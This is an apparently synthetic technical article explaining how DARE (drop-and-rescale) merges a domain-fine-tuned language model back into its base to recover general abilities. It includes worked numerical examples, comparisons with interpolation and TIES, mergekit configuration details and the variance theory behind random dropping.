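# Merging a domain-specialised language model with its base by drop-and-rescale (DARE)

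## What domain training costs a model and why it is merged with its base

Model merging combines two or more neural networks into one by doing arithmetic on their weights, with little or no further training. One method, DARE (short for "drop and rescale"), takes the changes that further training made to a base language model's weights, sets a random share of them to zero, scales up the rest to compensate, and adds the result to the base model. Developers of models for medicine, astronomy and other fields use such merges to recover general abilities that specialised training has damaged. Researchers still disagree about which abilities a merge preserves, and about whether the random dropping improves on a plain average of the two models.

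### From pretraining to a domain model

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its weights are the adjustable numbers inside that function. A small model has roughly three billion of them, and a large one has hundreds of billions. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to improve the model's predictions.

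Pretraining does this on an enormous body of general text. The pretrained model continues a passage fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks. Developers therefore add instruction tuning, which trains the model on requests paired with good replies and often also on people's preferences between replies. This produces the official instruct model. Many developers publish the weights of both versions, so outsiders can train either one further.

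Outsiders have two main ways to specialise a model in one field. Continued pretraining trains the model further on next-word prediction, using a large body of text from that field. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), for example, used 9.5 billion tokens of German medical web text in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example prompts paired with desired answers, typically thousands of them. Both methods produce a domain model. The base model is the general model whose weights a merge starts from, and it may be pretrained or instruction-tuned.

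The delta is the difference between a fine-tuned model and its base, entry by entry:

$$\Delta = \theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} - \theta_{\text{base}}$$

Here θ is the full list of a model's weights. If a weight is 0.40 in the base and 0.46 in the domain model, its entry in the delta is 0.06. The delta has one entry per weight and holds every change the extra training made. *MergeBench* (He, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), like much of the literature, calls it a task vector. A delta depends on the chosen base, so a domain model's delta against its pretrained ancestor is quite different from its delta against the official instruct model.

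### Forgetting

Training on one field often makes a model worse at other things, an effect called catastrophic forgetting, or simply forgetting. Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) measured a severe case in *InstructReplay*. They fine-tuned SmolLM3-3B, a small instruction-tuned model, on 9,600 question-and-answer pairs drawn from biomedical articles published after the model's release. Its accuracy on test questions about those articles rose by 21 percentage points. But on IFEval, a test of whether a model obeys checkable instructions such as a word limit or a required format, its accuracy fell from 71% to 9%.

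Across three small models and two fields, fine-tuning lowered scores on four tests that require written answers (in instruction following, mathematics, mixed reasoning and code) by an average of 35 points. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, changed by less than half a point on average. The researchers scored that exam by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the answer options, so the model did not have to write anything. The median reply to an IFEval prompt shrank from 190 words to 20. The training answers averaged about 30 tokens, and the models had learned to be brief as well as learning the facts. Asked for an all-lower-case letter urging a friend to vote, the fine-tuned SmolLM3 wrote a single eight-word sentence that began with a capital.

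Much of this forgetting is therefore a change in how the model answers. The older knowledge is still in the weights, so moving them part of the way back toward the base may recover some of what was lost. A badly damaged model can also keep its score on a multiple-choice exam, so that score alone is weak evidence that the model is intact.

Domain training can also harm models that have not been instruction-tuned. In *HyperRepair*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B on LEDGAR, a task of classifying contract clauses. The model's average score on twelve multiple-choice tests fell from 65.8 to 61.3. Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell from 39.3 to 3.6, and its score on the programming test HumanEval fell from 56.1 to 22.0.

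Other studies find much less damage. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, examined Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math, which were made by continued pretraining on code and mathematics. They counted the questions that flipped from right to wrong and subtracted the flips that guessing would explain. Forgetting was low to moderate, somewhat lower in larger models and higher in the mathematical ones. Instruction-following also suffered: a coder model might answer a question about a US president and then continue into program code. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) reports even less damage, with average accuracy over thirteen tests staying within 0.01 of the starting model's.

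The training data probably explains some of this spread, because short, uniform answers seem to do more harm than varied running text. The starting model matters too, because an instruction-tuned model has more abilities acquired after pretraining that it can lose. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) found that continued pretraining damaged these abilities more than others in models that Thomson Reuters adapted from open Qwen models for legal, tax and news work.

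### Averaging two sets of weights

The simplest merge is interpolation, a weighted average of the two models, weight by weight:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{domain}}$$

The merge weight λ sets how far the merged model is from the base. λ = 0 gives the base model and λ = 1 gives the domain model. At λ = 0.5, the weight in the earlier example is 0.43.

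Task arithmetic starts from the base and adds one or more deltas, each with its own merge weight:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda_1\Delta_1 + \lambda_2\Delta_2 + \dots$$

With a single delta, the two formulas are the same, because substituting θ<sub>domain</sub> − θ<sub>base</sub> for Δ turns the second into the first. DARE uses the task-arithmetic formula but replaces each delta with a randomly thinned and rescaled copy, so when there is only one delta, the natural comparison for DARE is an ordinary average.

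A third method, SLERP (spherical linear interpolation), averages two models' weights along an arc instead of a straight line, which keeps the merged weights from shrinking in overall magnitude at the midpoint. The arc and the line are nearly the same when the two models' weights are close together.

Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks usually does not yield a working model. In the doctoral thesis *Model Merging*, Crisostomi (2026) attributes this mainly to the order of a network's neurons, the units that make up each layer. That order is arbitrary, because swapping neuron 12 with neuron 840, and their connections to the next layer to match, changes the table of weights but not the function the network computes. Two training runs from different random starts settle on different orders, so an entry-by-entry average blends neurons that do unrelated jobs.

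Models that descend from one pretrained ancestor mostly avoid this problem, because pretraining has already fixed which neuron does what and fine-tuning moves the weights comparatively little. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, connect this to mode connectivity, the finding that paths of low error often link separate good solutions. Models that share part of their training history can therefore be averaged with little loss, while models from different ancestors first need a step that matches up their neurons.

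Merging can fail even when two models share an ancestor. He et al. cite CodeLlama and Llama-2-Chat, both descended from Llama 2, which performed markedly worse when merged. They attribute such failures to differences in tokenisation (how a model splits text into tokens) and architecture. Adding field-specific tokens to a domain model's vocabulary causes a mild form of the same problem, because the base has no weights for those tokens.

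### One delta or two

Builders use the phrase "merging with the base" for two different operations, and evidence about one does not automatically carry over to the other.

In the one-delta arrangement, the base is the model from which domain training started. Doll and colleagues continued pretraining eight instruction-tuned Qwen models on the German medical text, then merged each with its original version by SLERP. On a German version of GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, their four-billion-weight Qwen3 model scored 71.2% before the medical training, 57.9% after it and 72.2% after the merge. Chen and colleagues used plain interpolation for the same purpose, merging the models from just before and just after continued pretraining.

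The base is usually instruction-tuned, since the merge has no other source of assistant-like behaviour. The merge weight sets the merged model's position on the line between the base and the domain model. Moving towards the base undoes some of the domain training in every parameter, and only testing can show whether the model regains general ability faster than it loses domain knowledge.

The two-delta arrangement has three models in it. A builder trains the pretrained model further on domain text. The developer has separately made the official instruct model from the same pretrained model. The two are siblings, and the merge adds both of their deltas to the common ancestor:

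$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{pretrained}} + \lambda_1\Delta_{\text{domain}} + \lambda_2\Delta_{\text{instruct}}$$

This detour avoids training the instruct model directly on raw domain text, which is very different from the conversations that shaped it and can disturb its instruction-following. *Rethinking Full-Weight LoRA with Domain and Task Adapter Scaling for Question Answering* (2026), a study of Portuguese oil-well drilling reports, describes two methods that do this. Chat Vector continues pretraining the pretrained model, then adds the difference between the original pretrained and instruct versions. Shadow-FT also trains the pretrained model but adds the resulting update to the instruct model, which works because the two models have very similar weights. When both merge weights are 1, the two methods give the same sum.

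In the rearranged formula, the ancestor's weights are multiplied by 1 − λ₁ − λ₂. If the two merge weights add up to 1, the ancestor cancels out and the merge is a weighted average of the two siblings. If both are 1, the ancestor's factor is −1, and the merged model lies off the line that joins the siblings. Both deltas are then at full strength, and they partly cancel wherever they change the same weight in opposite directions. Researchers call this interference, and most of the more elaborate merging methods aim to reduce it. A merge with only one delta has no interference, so any benefit from dropping some of the delta's entries would have to come from something else.

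### Why builders merge, and what else they could do

Builders merge a domain model with its base mainly to recover general ability. Crisostomi describes this as a common practice that researchers have studied less systematically than other kinds of merging, and gives as examples language models tuned for bioacoustics and for robotics, whose builders used a merge to restore instruction-following. *AMARIS* (Kang, Chin and colleagues, 2026) shows this loss in ODA-Fin-RL-8B, a finance model trained from the instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B. The finance model scored 83.47 on a finance test, against 79.23 for Qwen3-8B, but only 62.85 against 88.17 on IFEval, which tests instruction-following. It also did worse on graduate-level science questions.

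The other reasons for merging are practical. A merge needs only the finished weights, not the original training data, which hospitals or law firms may be unable to share. It also needs no training run, and Arcee AI's *mergekit*, an open-source merging toolkit, can do the arithmetic on an ordinary processor or a graphics card with 8 GB of memory. The result is a single model that takes no more compute to run than either parent.

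He and colleagues note, however, that task arithmetic, TIES (a method that trims small delta entries and settles sign conflicts by vote) and DARE all need validation data to choose the merge weight and the share of entries to keep. Trying many settings on a large model takes considerable computing time. Harmon and colleagues also concluded from their own tests that merging does not reliably reduce forgetting.

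There are other ways to limit the damage:

- **Mixing in general data.** Trainers can blend general text or general instructions into the domain data, and Shi and colleagues cut the average loss on five general tests from 28.1 points to 2.4 by having each model rehearse its own earlier answers. Work by Kotha and Liang that *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites suggests that such rehearsal can even raise the domain score.
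- **Gentler training.** Chen and colleagues tried a lower learning rate (smaller steps), a shorter run, and low-rank adaptation, which trains a small add-on in place of all the weights; each saved some general ability and gave up domain learning to a similar extent.
- **Further general training afterwards.** This can restore what the domain training took away, but, as Chen and colleagues point out, its cost grows with the amount forgotten.
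- **Running two models.** Keeping the base and the domain model side by side loses nothing, at the price of storing and serving both and of deciding which one should receive each question.

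## How a drop-and-rescale merge is carried out

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2024) introduced DARE in *Language Models are Super Mario* for models that had gone through supervised fine-tuning. They used it to set some of the deltas of several such models to zero before adding the deltas together. The procedure is the same for merging a single domain model back into its base. It needs the weights of both models, a random number generator, a drop rate p and a merge weight λ.

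### The steps

1. Subtract the base model's weights from the domain model's weights. The result is the delta.
2. Draw a random mask with one entry per weight. Each entry is independently 0 with probability p and 1 with probability 1 − p.
3. Multiply the delta by the mask, which sets a share of about p of its entries to zero.
4. Divide the surviving entries by 1 − p.
5. Multiply the result by λ.
6. Add it to the base model's weights.

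As a formula, with m for the mask and ⊙ for entry-by-entry multiplication:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,\frac{m \odot \Delta}{1-p}$$

The division in step 4 compensates for the entries set to zero. Each entry is kept with probability 1 − p and, if kept, multiplied by 1/(1 − p), so its average over many masks equals its original value. Kept entries double at p = 0.5 and grow tenfold at p = 0.9.

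Where DARE zeroes an entry of the delta, the merged model has the base's weight, so dropping does not make the model smaller or faster. Ordinary pruning, by contrast, zeroes the weights themselves. Dropout, a training technique, applies the same drop-and-rescale arithmetic to a network's intermediate outputs. It draws a new mask at every training step and drops nothing once training ends, whereas DARE draws its mask once and the effect is permanent.

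For two deltas, the software draws a separate mask for each:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda_1\,\frac{m_1 \odot \Delta_1}{1-p} + \lambda_2\,\frac{m_2 \odot \Delta_2}{1-p}$$

Yu and colleagues use one λ for all the deltas in a merge. Most merging software accepts a different λ for each model.

Some software also limits which weights the mask covers. *DARE (Distributed Representations for model mergEd models)*, a documentation page for the open-source merging library FusionBench, recommends masking only the weight matrices of linear layers in language models, which make up most of the model. The deltas of the remaining parameters, such as those that normalise a layer's output, then go into the merge unchanged.

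### A worked example

This example uses four weights, a drop rate of 0.5, and a random mask that keeps the first and third entries. Yu and colleagues found that most delta entries in their fine-tuned 13-billion-weight models were below 0.002, so the changes in this example are slightly large but of a realistic order of magnitude.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
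| Base model | 0.500 | −0.200 | 0.100 | 0.300 |
| Domain model | 0.502 | −0.201 | 0.104 | 0.298 |
| Delta | 0.002 | −0.001 | 0.004 | −0.002 |
| Delta after the drop | 0.002 | 0 | 0.004 | 0 |
| Delta after rescaling | 0.004 | 0 | 0.008 | 0 |
| **DARE, λ = 1** | 0.504 | −0.200 | 0.108 | 0.300 |
| Interpolation, λ = 1 | 0.502 | −0.201 | 0.104 | 0.298 |
| **DARE, λ = 0.5** | 0.502 | −0.200 | 0.104 | 0.300 |
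| Interpolation, λ = 0.5 | 0.501 | −0.2005 | 0.102 | 0.299 |

At λ = 1, interpolation returns the domain model, but DARE returns a model that differs from both the domain model and the base. DARE moves weights 1 and 3 twice as far from the base as domain training did and leaves weights 2 and 4 at their base values.

### With one delta, DARE is interpolation plus random noise

Suppose the mask had kept the second and fourth entries instead. At λ = 1 the merged weights would be 0.500, −0.202, 0.100 and 0.296. The average of this merge and the one in the table is 0.502, −0.201, 0.104 and 0.298, which is the domain model exactly. The same holds in general. Averaged over all possible masks, a DARE merge with one delta is the interpolation with the same λ:

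$$\mathbb{E}[\theta_{\text{merged}}] = \theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda\Delta = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{domain}}$$

A single merge uses a single mask, however, and so departs from this average. For a weight whose delta entry is Δᵢ, the standard deviation of the departure is

$$\lambda\,|\Delta_i|\,\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

The noise is therefore proportional to the change that interpolation would have made, and grows quickly with the drop rate:

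| Drop rate p | Density 1 − p | Growth of surviving entries | Noise, relative to the intended change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.1× | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2× | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 5× | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 10× | 3 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 100× | about 10 |

At p = 0.5, the noise on each weight is already as large as the change itself. A model can tolerate this because each internal output sums contributions from thousands of weights, and their independent errors partly cancel.

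A higher drop rate p typically moves the merged model further from the base, even though more of its weights equal the base's, because rescaling enlarges the changes to the remaining weights. At p = 0.9, about nine weights in ten equal the base's, but each of the others has moved ten times as far as it would in an interpolation with the same λ. The straight-line distance between the merged model's weights and the base's is typically about three times as large as it would be with that interpolation. λ is the setting to change to bring the merged model closer to the base.

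The mask is random, so it cannot single out the delta entries that caused forgetting. If a one-delta DARE merge recovers general ability, the first explanation to rule out is that its λ was below 1, which can be checked by comparing the merge with interpolation at the same λ. If DARE does better than interpolation over several masks, the noise must be helping in some way that is not visible in the averages.

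Without rescaling, the merge is on average an interpolation between the two parent models with merge weight λ(1 − p), so raising the drop rate p has the same average effect as lowering λ. For example, p = 0.5 and λ = 1 give a merge centred on the midpoint between the parents. FusionBench and several other tools have a switch for turning rescaling off.

### When λ equals the density, each weight comes whole from one parent

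A surviving weight in a one-delta merge ends up at

$$\theta_{\text{base}} + \frac{\lambda}{1-p}\,\Delta$$

If λ = 1 − p, the fraction λ/(1 − p) equals 1 and each surviving weight is exactly the domain model's, while each dropped weight is exactly the base's. The merged model then takes a share 1 − p of its weights from the domain model and a share p from the base, as in the λ = 0.5 row of the table. A separate random draw decides the source of each weight, even among the thousands entering a single neuron.

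The surviving weights overshoot the domain model if λ is larger than the density and stop short of it if λ is smaller. In the example with λ = 1 and density 0.5, they move twice as far from the base as they did in the domain model. The ratio of λ to density is worth calculating for any published recipe, because λ alone gives the average position of the merged model but not how far its individual weights have moved.

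### With two deltas, the nominated base can cancel out

When two merge weights add up to 1, the common ancestor cancels out of a task-arithmetic merge, but with DARE it cancels only on average. Take a domain model and an official instruct model, both made from the same pretrained base, with λ = 0.5 for each and p = 0.5. Each weight of the merged model has four possible values, all equally likely:

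| What the two masks keep | Chance | Merged weight |
|---|---|---|
| Neither entry | 25% | base |
| Only the domain entry | 25% | domain |
| Only the instruct entry | 25% | instruct |
| Both entries | 25% | domain + instruct − base |

At p = 0.5, the four possible values of a merged weight average to (domain + instruct)/2, which doesn't include the base. But a quarter of the merged weights are the same as in the pretrained base, and this share rises to 81% at p = 0.9.

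The choice of base also affects the size of the noise. If nothing is dropped and the merge weights add up to 1, the result is the same whichever model is the base. Dropping changes this, because a more distant base produces larger deltas and therefore more noise. Using the official instruct model as the base and merging in only the domain model at λ = 0.5 gives the same result on average as the merge in the table, but with different noise.

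FusionBench attributes the benefit of dropping to reduced interference between the deltas, since independent masks leave most positions with a change from only one model. At p = 0.5, however, exactly one entry survives at only 50% of positions, while both survive at 25% and neither at 25%. At p = 0.9, both survive at only 1% of positions and exactly one at 18%, but each surviving entry is scaled to ten times its original size. Dropping therefore reduces collisions between deltas but adds noise to each delta, and which effect is larger cannot be determined from arithmetic alone.

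### TIES

TIES also aims to reduce interference, but it chooses entries by rule instead of at random. Given two or more deltas from the same base, it works as follows.

- Trimming: in each delta, TIES keeps a chosen share of the entries, those with the largest absolute values, and sets the others to zero.
- Sign vote: at each position, it adds up the trimmed entries and takes the sign of the total. Hugging Face's *Model merge*, the documentation for the company's tools for merging fine-tuned add-ons, also offers a vote that counts how many entries are positive and how many negative, whatever their size.
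- Averaging: it averages the entries that have the winning sign and ignores the rest. Hugging Face's code, published as *merge utils*, divides by the number of agreeing entries, not by the number of models.

The merge multiplies the result by λ and adds it to the base. Suppose the base in the worked example is a pretrained model whose official instruct version has the delta in the second row below. TIES trims the smallest quarter of each delta, which here is one entry.

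| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain delta | 0.002 | −0.001 | 0.004 | −0.002 |
| Instruct delta | 0.003 | 0.001 | −0.003 | −0.004 |
| Domain delta, trimmed | 0.002 | 0 | 0.004 | −0.002 |
| Instruct delta, trimmed | 0.003 | 0 | −0.003 | −0.004 |
| Winning sign | + | none | + | − |
| **TIES** | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.004 | −0.003 |
| Plain average | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.0005 | −0.003 |

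The two methods differ only at weight 3, where the deltas point in opposite directions. A plain average nearly cancels both changes, while TIES keeps the domain model's change in full and discards the instruct model's. This protects one ability, possibly at the expense of the other. TIES chooses which change to keep by the size of the entries, which may not match their importance.

TIES depends on the chosen base, which determines the size and sign of every delta entry, and therefore which entries survive trimming and which sign is kept. The base does not cancel out even when the merge weights add up to 1.

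### DARE-linear and DARE-TIES

PaddleNLP's *PaddlePaddle Large Model Suite Model Fusion Documentation* describes a merging method by how it thins the deltas and how it combines them. TIES uses trimming and the sign vote. DARE-linear uses random dropping and a plain weighted sum, and is the two-delta formula given above. DARE-TIES uses random dropping and the sign vote.

In MindNLP's *merge utils*, a port of Hugging Face's implementation to another framework, DARE-TIES drops and rescales each delta, takes the sign vote, multiplies the deltas by their merge weights, and then averages the entries that agree with the vote. The vote comes before the weighting, so a delta with a small λ counts as much in it as one with a large λ. Weighting first would give heavily weighted deltas more influence over the vote, so programs that use different orders can produce different models from the same settings.

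Yu and colleagues tested a slightly different version, running DARE first and then all of TIES, including the trimming step, which kept 50%, 70% or 90% of entries. Trimming removes the entries with the smallest magnitudes first, starting with those that DARE has set to zero. If DARE has dropped 80% of a delta and trimming keeps half, trimming has no effect.

Random dropping also weakens the vote. A conflict can arise only where both entries survive, which happens at a share (1 − p)² of positions. That is a quarter of them at p = 0.5 and one in a hundred at p = 0.9. Let x and y be two delta entries with opposite signs, x being the larger in size. With λ = 1 for both deltas, DARE-TIES in the Hugging Face version gives on average

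$$x + p\,y$$

With nothing dropped, the average change is x, the pure vote. As p approaches 1, it approaches the plain sum x + y. At weight 3 of the example, the average change falls from 0.004 with no dropping to 0.0025 at p = 0.5 and 0.0013 at p = 0.9.

Where the two entries x and y have the same sign, the average merged value is (x + y)(1 + p)/2, where p is the drop rate. This rises from the mean of the two entries at p = 0 towards their sum at high p, because an entry is not averaged with the other when only one of them is kept. Raising the drop rate in a two-delta DARE-TIES merge therefore also strengthens the merge, as a larger λ would. An experiment that varies p and holds λ fixed changes both the noise and the effective merge weight.

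With a single delta, the sign vote has no effect because there are no other deltas to compare, and there is nothing to average. DARE-TIES and DARE-linear therefore produce the same model from the same mask. Many builders have used DARE-TIES to merge one domain model with its base, which is equivalent to plain DARE.

### Writing the merge in mergekit

In *mergekit*, a toolkit from Arcee AI, the builder describes the merge in a short text file and runs `mergekit-yaml` with that file's name and an output folder. The file below specifies a one-delta merge with p = 0.5 and λ = 0.5, using placeholder model names.

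```yaml
merge_method: dare_ties
base_model: our-lab/general-instruct
models:
  - model: our-lab/general-instruct
  - model: our-lab/medical-instruct
    parameters:
      density: 0.5
      weight: 0.5
parameters:
  normalize: false
dtype: bfloat16
random_seed: 42
tokenizer:
  source: base
chat_template: auto
```

`base_model` names the model that the software subtracts from the others and adds back at the end. Here it is instruction-tuned, and it has no settings in the model list because it has no delta. For a two-delta merge, the builder would set `base_model` to the pretrained ancestor and list the domain model and the official instruct model, each with its own density and weight.

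`density` is the share of delta entries to keep, so a drop rate of 0.8 is a density of 0.2. PaddleNLP's `reserve_p` is also the share to keep and defaults to 0.7, while FusionBench's `sparsity_ratio` is the share to drop. Copying a value from one tool to another without checking which share it sets can drop many more entries than intended.

At a density of 1, DARE drops nothing. DARE-linear is then task arithmetic, and DARE-TIES is TIES without trimming. With only one delta, both are interpolation between the base and the specialised model. A model whose recipe lists a DARE method at density 1 therefore provides no evidence about the effect of dropping.

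The `weight` parameter sets λ. Arcee AI lets builders set it, like density, for a whole merge, for one model or for a range of layers, and the narrower setting overrides the broader one. If builders supply a list of values, λ changes gradually from the first layer to the last. They can also filter by the names of the weight tables to give attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text, a different λ from feed-forward layers, which process each position separately.

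Setting `random_seed` makes a second run draw the same mask. Without a recorded seed, nobody can rebuild a DARE merge exactly from its recipe. Even with the same seed, a GPU and a CPU may draw different masks. Merging twice with the same seed and comparing the files will confirm that the software has applied the setting.

`dtype` sets the number format for the merging arithmetic. The common choice, bfloat16, uses 16 bits per number. Between 0.5 and 1, its neighbouring values are about 0.004 apart, so it rounds the interpolated weight of 0.501 in the worked example to 0.500. Most weights in a language model are much smaller than that, and the spacing shrinks with them, but light fine-tuning also makes very small changes. When the two parents' values are neighbours in bfloat16, any interpolation between them rounds to one parent or the other. The 32-bit format float32 avoids most of this rounding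 but uses twice the memory.

The `tokenizer` setting determines the merged model's vocabulary. `base` uses the base model's vocabulary, and `union` combines the vocabularies of all the models. A domain model with extra medical tokens needs `union`, or the merge will lose them. When only one model has a token, Arcee AI's software copies that model's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the network, into the others before merging. The new token's delta is then zero, so the merged model keeps the domain model's embedding exactly, although the merge changes the layers that process it. According to an earlier version of the documentation, the software uses the base model's tokenizer if the builder doesn't specify one, and Arcee AI warns that this cuts the embedding tables down to the smallest size among the models.

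`chat_template` sets the pattern of markers that separates a user's message from the model's reply. The value `auto` selects the most common template among the input models. If a domain model and its base have different templates, neither is more common, so the builder should name the intended one. A wrong template can make a sound merge appear broken on any instruction-following test, because the prompts no longer resemble those the model was trained on.

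### Whether the software normalises the merge weights

Normalising divides each merge weight by the sum of all the weights, so that they add up to 1. This is harmless and usually desirable for plain averaging. *mergekit*'s code for plain averaging, reproduced in an NVIDIA introduction to merging, normalises by dividing the weighted sum of the models by the sum of the weights.

Normalising the merge weights makes λ irrelevant in a one-delta DARE merge, because λ is the only weight and dividing it by itself gives 1. The software adds the full rescaled delta whatever value of λ the builder sets, so the merged model is on average the domain model, with noise. In a two-delta merge, normalising turns weights of 1 and 1 into 0.5 and 0.5, so the builder cannot add both deltas at full strength.

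The documentation doesn't make clear whether *mergekit* normalises by default for DARE. Arcee AI's earlier guide says that normalising is the default under plain averaging, that task arithmetic takes the same parameters, that TIES also takes density, and that DARE-TIES takes the same parameters as TIES. Read literally, that makes normalising the default for DARE-TIES too. But *mergekit-evolve*, Arcee AI's guide to a companion tool, lists `normalize` as optional and shows it switched off in a DARE-TIES example. PaddleNLP's tool leaves normalising off by default, and Hugging Face's DARE-linear function computes a plain weighted sum.

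Normalising makes a large difference to the merged model. Merge Crew, a group of model builders on Hugging Face, recommends a DARE-TIES recipe that merges the Norwegian model NorskGPT-Mistral-7b into another model, named as the base, with density 0.53 and weight 0.6. Without normalising, the merged model lies on average 60% of the way from the base to the Norwegian model, and each surviving weight moves by 1.13 times its delta. With normalising, the merged model is on average the same as the Norwegian model, and each surviving weight moves by 1.89 times its delta. The recipe does not mention `normalize`, so a reader cannot tell which merge it describes.

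Setting `normalize: false` in the file, as in the example above, ensures the software does not normalise. To check an existing recipe, a builder can run the merge twice with the same seed and different values of λ. If the outputs are identical, the software is normalising.

### Choosing the settings

No formula gives the best p and λ. Yu and colleagues tried merge weights of 0.5 to 1.0 for their language models. FusionBench lists a typical drop rate of 0.5 and a usual λ range of 0.1 to 1.0, and advises tuning λ on a held-out validation set. PaddleNLP's default corresponds to p = 0.3. Merge Crew says DARE-TIES seems to work better than other methods, but gives no comparison. These values are starting points, and several come from merges of many models, where interference is a problem. A merge with only one delta does not have that problem.

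It is sensible to choose λ by plain interpolation first, scoring a few values on both domain questions and general tests, and then add dropping at the best λ to measure its effect. Using only one kind of test can mislead, because scores tend to be highest with λ near 1 on domain questions and near 0 on general tests.

Arcee AI's *mergekit-evolve* automates the search. It builds a batch of merges with different settings, scores each on tests the builder has chosen, and uses an evolutionary algorithm to pick settings for the next batch close to those of the better merges. It can give each block of layers its own settings and treat attention and feed-forward layers separately, which the guide recommends for models trained on different prompt formats. The default limit is 100 merges, though the guide warns that a run may exceed it by half.

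Picking the best of 100 merges on one set of test questions inflates its score, and DARE's random dropping makes this worse because some masks happen to suit those questions. The builder needs a fresh set of questions for the final score. Repeating the merge with the same settings and a few different seeds will show how much of the gain came from the settings.

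## Theory: why most of a weight change can be dropped, and when it cannot

At a drop rate of 0.9, the noise that DARE adds to a weight is typically three times as large as the change from domain training, yet many fine-tuned models keep working. Researchers have explained this with increasingly exact arguments, and the latest gives a formula for what fraction of the weight changes DARE can drop before the noise is as large as the effect of the training.

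### Rescaling preserves the average output

Yu and colleagues based their explanation on averages. Most of a language model's weights belong to linear layers, in which each output is a weighted sum of the layer's inputs. Write xⱼ for the inputs, wⱼ for the base's weights and Δwⱼ for the matching delta entries. Leaving out any constant offset, one output of the domain model is

$$h = \sum_j w_j x_j + \sum_j \Delta w_j x_j$$

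The sum on the left is the base model's output, which DARE does not change. Rescaling keeps each delta entry's average over all masks at its original value. The sum on the right multiplies each entry by a fixed input and adds the results, so its average also stays at its original value. The average output therefore equals the domain model's output.

Yu and colleagues tested this in WizardMath-7B, a mathematics model fine-tuned from the pretrained Llama 2. They compared each layer's outputs before and after dropping by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. With rescaling, the similarity stayed above 0.95 even at p = 0.9. Without rescaling, it fell to about 0.85 at p = 0.5 and 0.68 at p = 0.9.

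The DARE paper calls its argument a rough proof. The argument treats one layer with fixed inputs, but in a whole network the noise from one layer alters the inputs to the next, and the nonlinear functions between layers do not preserve averages. A more serious gap is that the argument concerns the average over masks, while a merge draws only one. That average is correct at any drop rate, including p = 0.9999, where one entry in ten thousand survives at ten thousand times its size. Yet the 7- and 13-billion-weight versions of WizardMath already failed at p = 0.99, so something other than the average must set the limit.

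### How far a single mask strays from the average

The spread of the output around its average follows from the same formula. Let cⱼ = Δwⱼxⱼ be the contribution of one delta entry to the output. After DARE the contribution is mⱼcⱼ/(1 − p), where mⱼ is the entry's mask value. The variance of mⱼ is p(1 − p), so the variance of mⱼ/(1 − p) is p/(1 − p). The mask draws each entry independently, so the variances add up:

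$$\operatorname{Var}(h) = \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j (\Delta w_j x_j)^2$$

The noise depends on the sum of the squared contributions, but the intended change is their plain sum, in which positive and negative terms can cancel. The two can therefore differ greatly. The table gives the noise (one standard deviation) as a percentage of the intended change for an output with 4,096 inputs, where every contribution has size 1 and only the signs vary.

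| Signs of the contributions | Intended change | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All positive | 4,096 | 1.6% | 4.7% | 16% |
| 60% positive, 40% negative | 819 | 7.8% | 23% | 78% |
| Random | about 64 | 100% | 300% | 995% |

At a given p, the noise is the same in every row, at 64 for p = 0.5, 192 for p = 0.9 and 637 for p = 0.99. The rows differ in how far the contributions push the output in one direction. Even a modest majority of one sign is enough to preserve the output when half the delta is dropped. With random signs, the noise at p = 0.5 is as large as the intended change.

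### A bound on the damage to one output

Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *DARE the Extreme*, turned the spread into a bound. They asked how far DARE can move one output of a layer away from the domain model's value. For drop rates above one half, their theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − η,

$$|h_{\text{DARE}} - h_{\text{domain}}| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2p}{1-p}}\;\sqrt{\sum_j (\Delta w_j x_j)^2}\;\sqrt{\ln\frac{2}{\eta}}$$

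The paper writes the middle factor in terms of the mean and variance of the contributions, which gives the same sum of squares. For drop rates up to one half, the factor that depends on p has a different form, and the printed theorem omits a square root that appears in the proof.

The bound grows with p at the same rate as the standard deviation, and the central limit theorem implies that no slower rate would be correct when a layer has many inputs. At p = 0.9 and η = 0.05, the bound allows a shift of about eight times the root of the sum of squares, while the standard deviation is three times that root.

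Deng and colleagues used this formula to identify two causes of failure. The first is a large rescaling factor, 1/(1 − p), which magnifies the entries that survive. They addressed this by choosing a smaller factor. The second is a delta whose contributions are large, which they addressed by penalising large weight changes during fine-tuning.

Deltas vary greatly in size. Deng and colleagues measured four mathematics models against the pretrained Llama-2-7B. The average delta entry was between 0.0004 and 0.0007 in three of them, but 0.017 in MetaMath-Llemma-7B, whose training included Proof-Pile-2, a large collection of mathematical text. Yu and colleagues also found that continued pretraining produced changes of around 0.03, while those from supervised fine-tuning rarely exceeded 0.002.

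The bound is less reliable when a single input dominates. Suppose an output has only one input and p = 0.99. The entry has a 1% chance of surviving, and if it does, the output shifts by 99 times the entry's contribution. For η = 0.005 the bound is only 34 times the contribution, so it fails. Real layers have thousands of inputs, but a few can be far larger than the rest. In MetaMath-Llemma-7B, removing only the delta entries attached to one such input cut accuracy on school mathematics problems from 64.5% to 48%.

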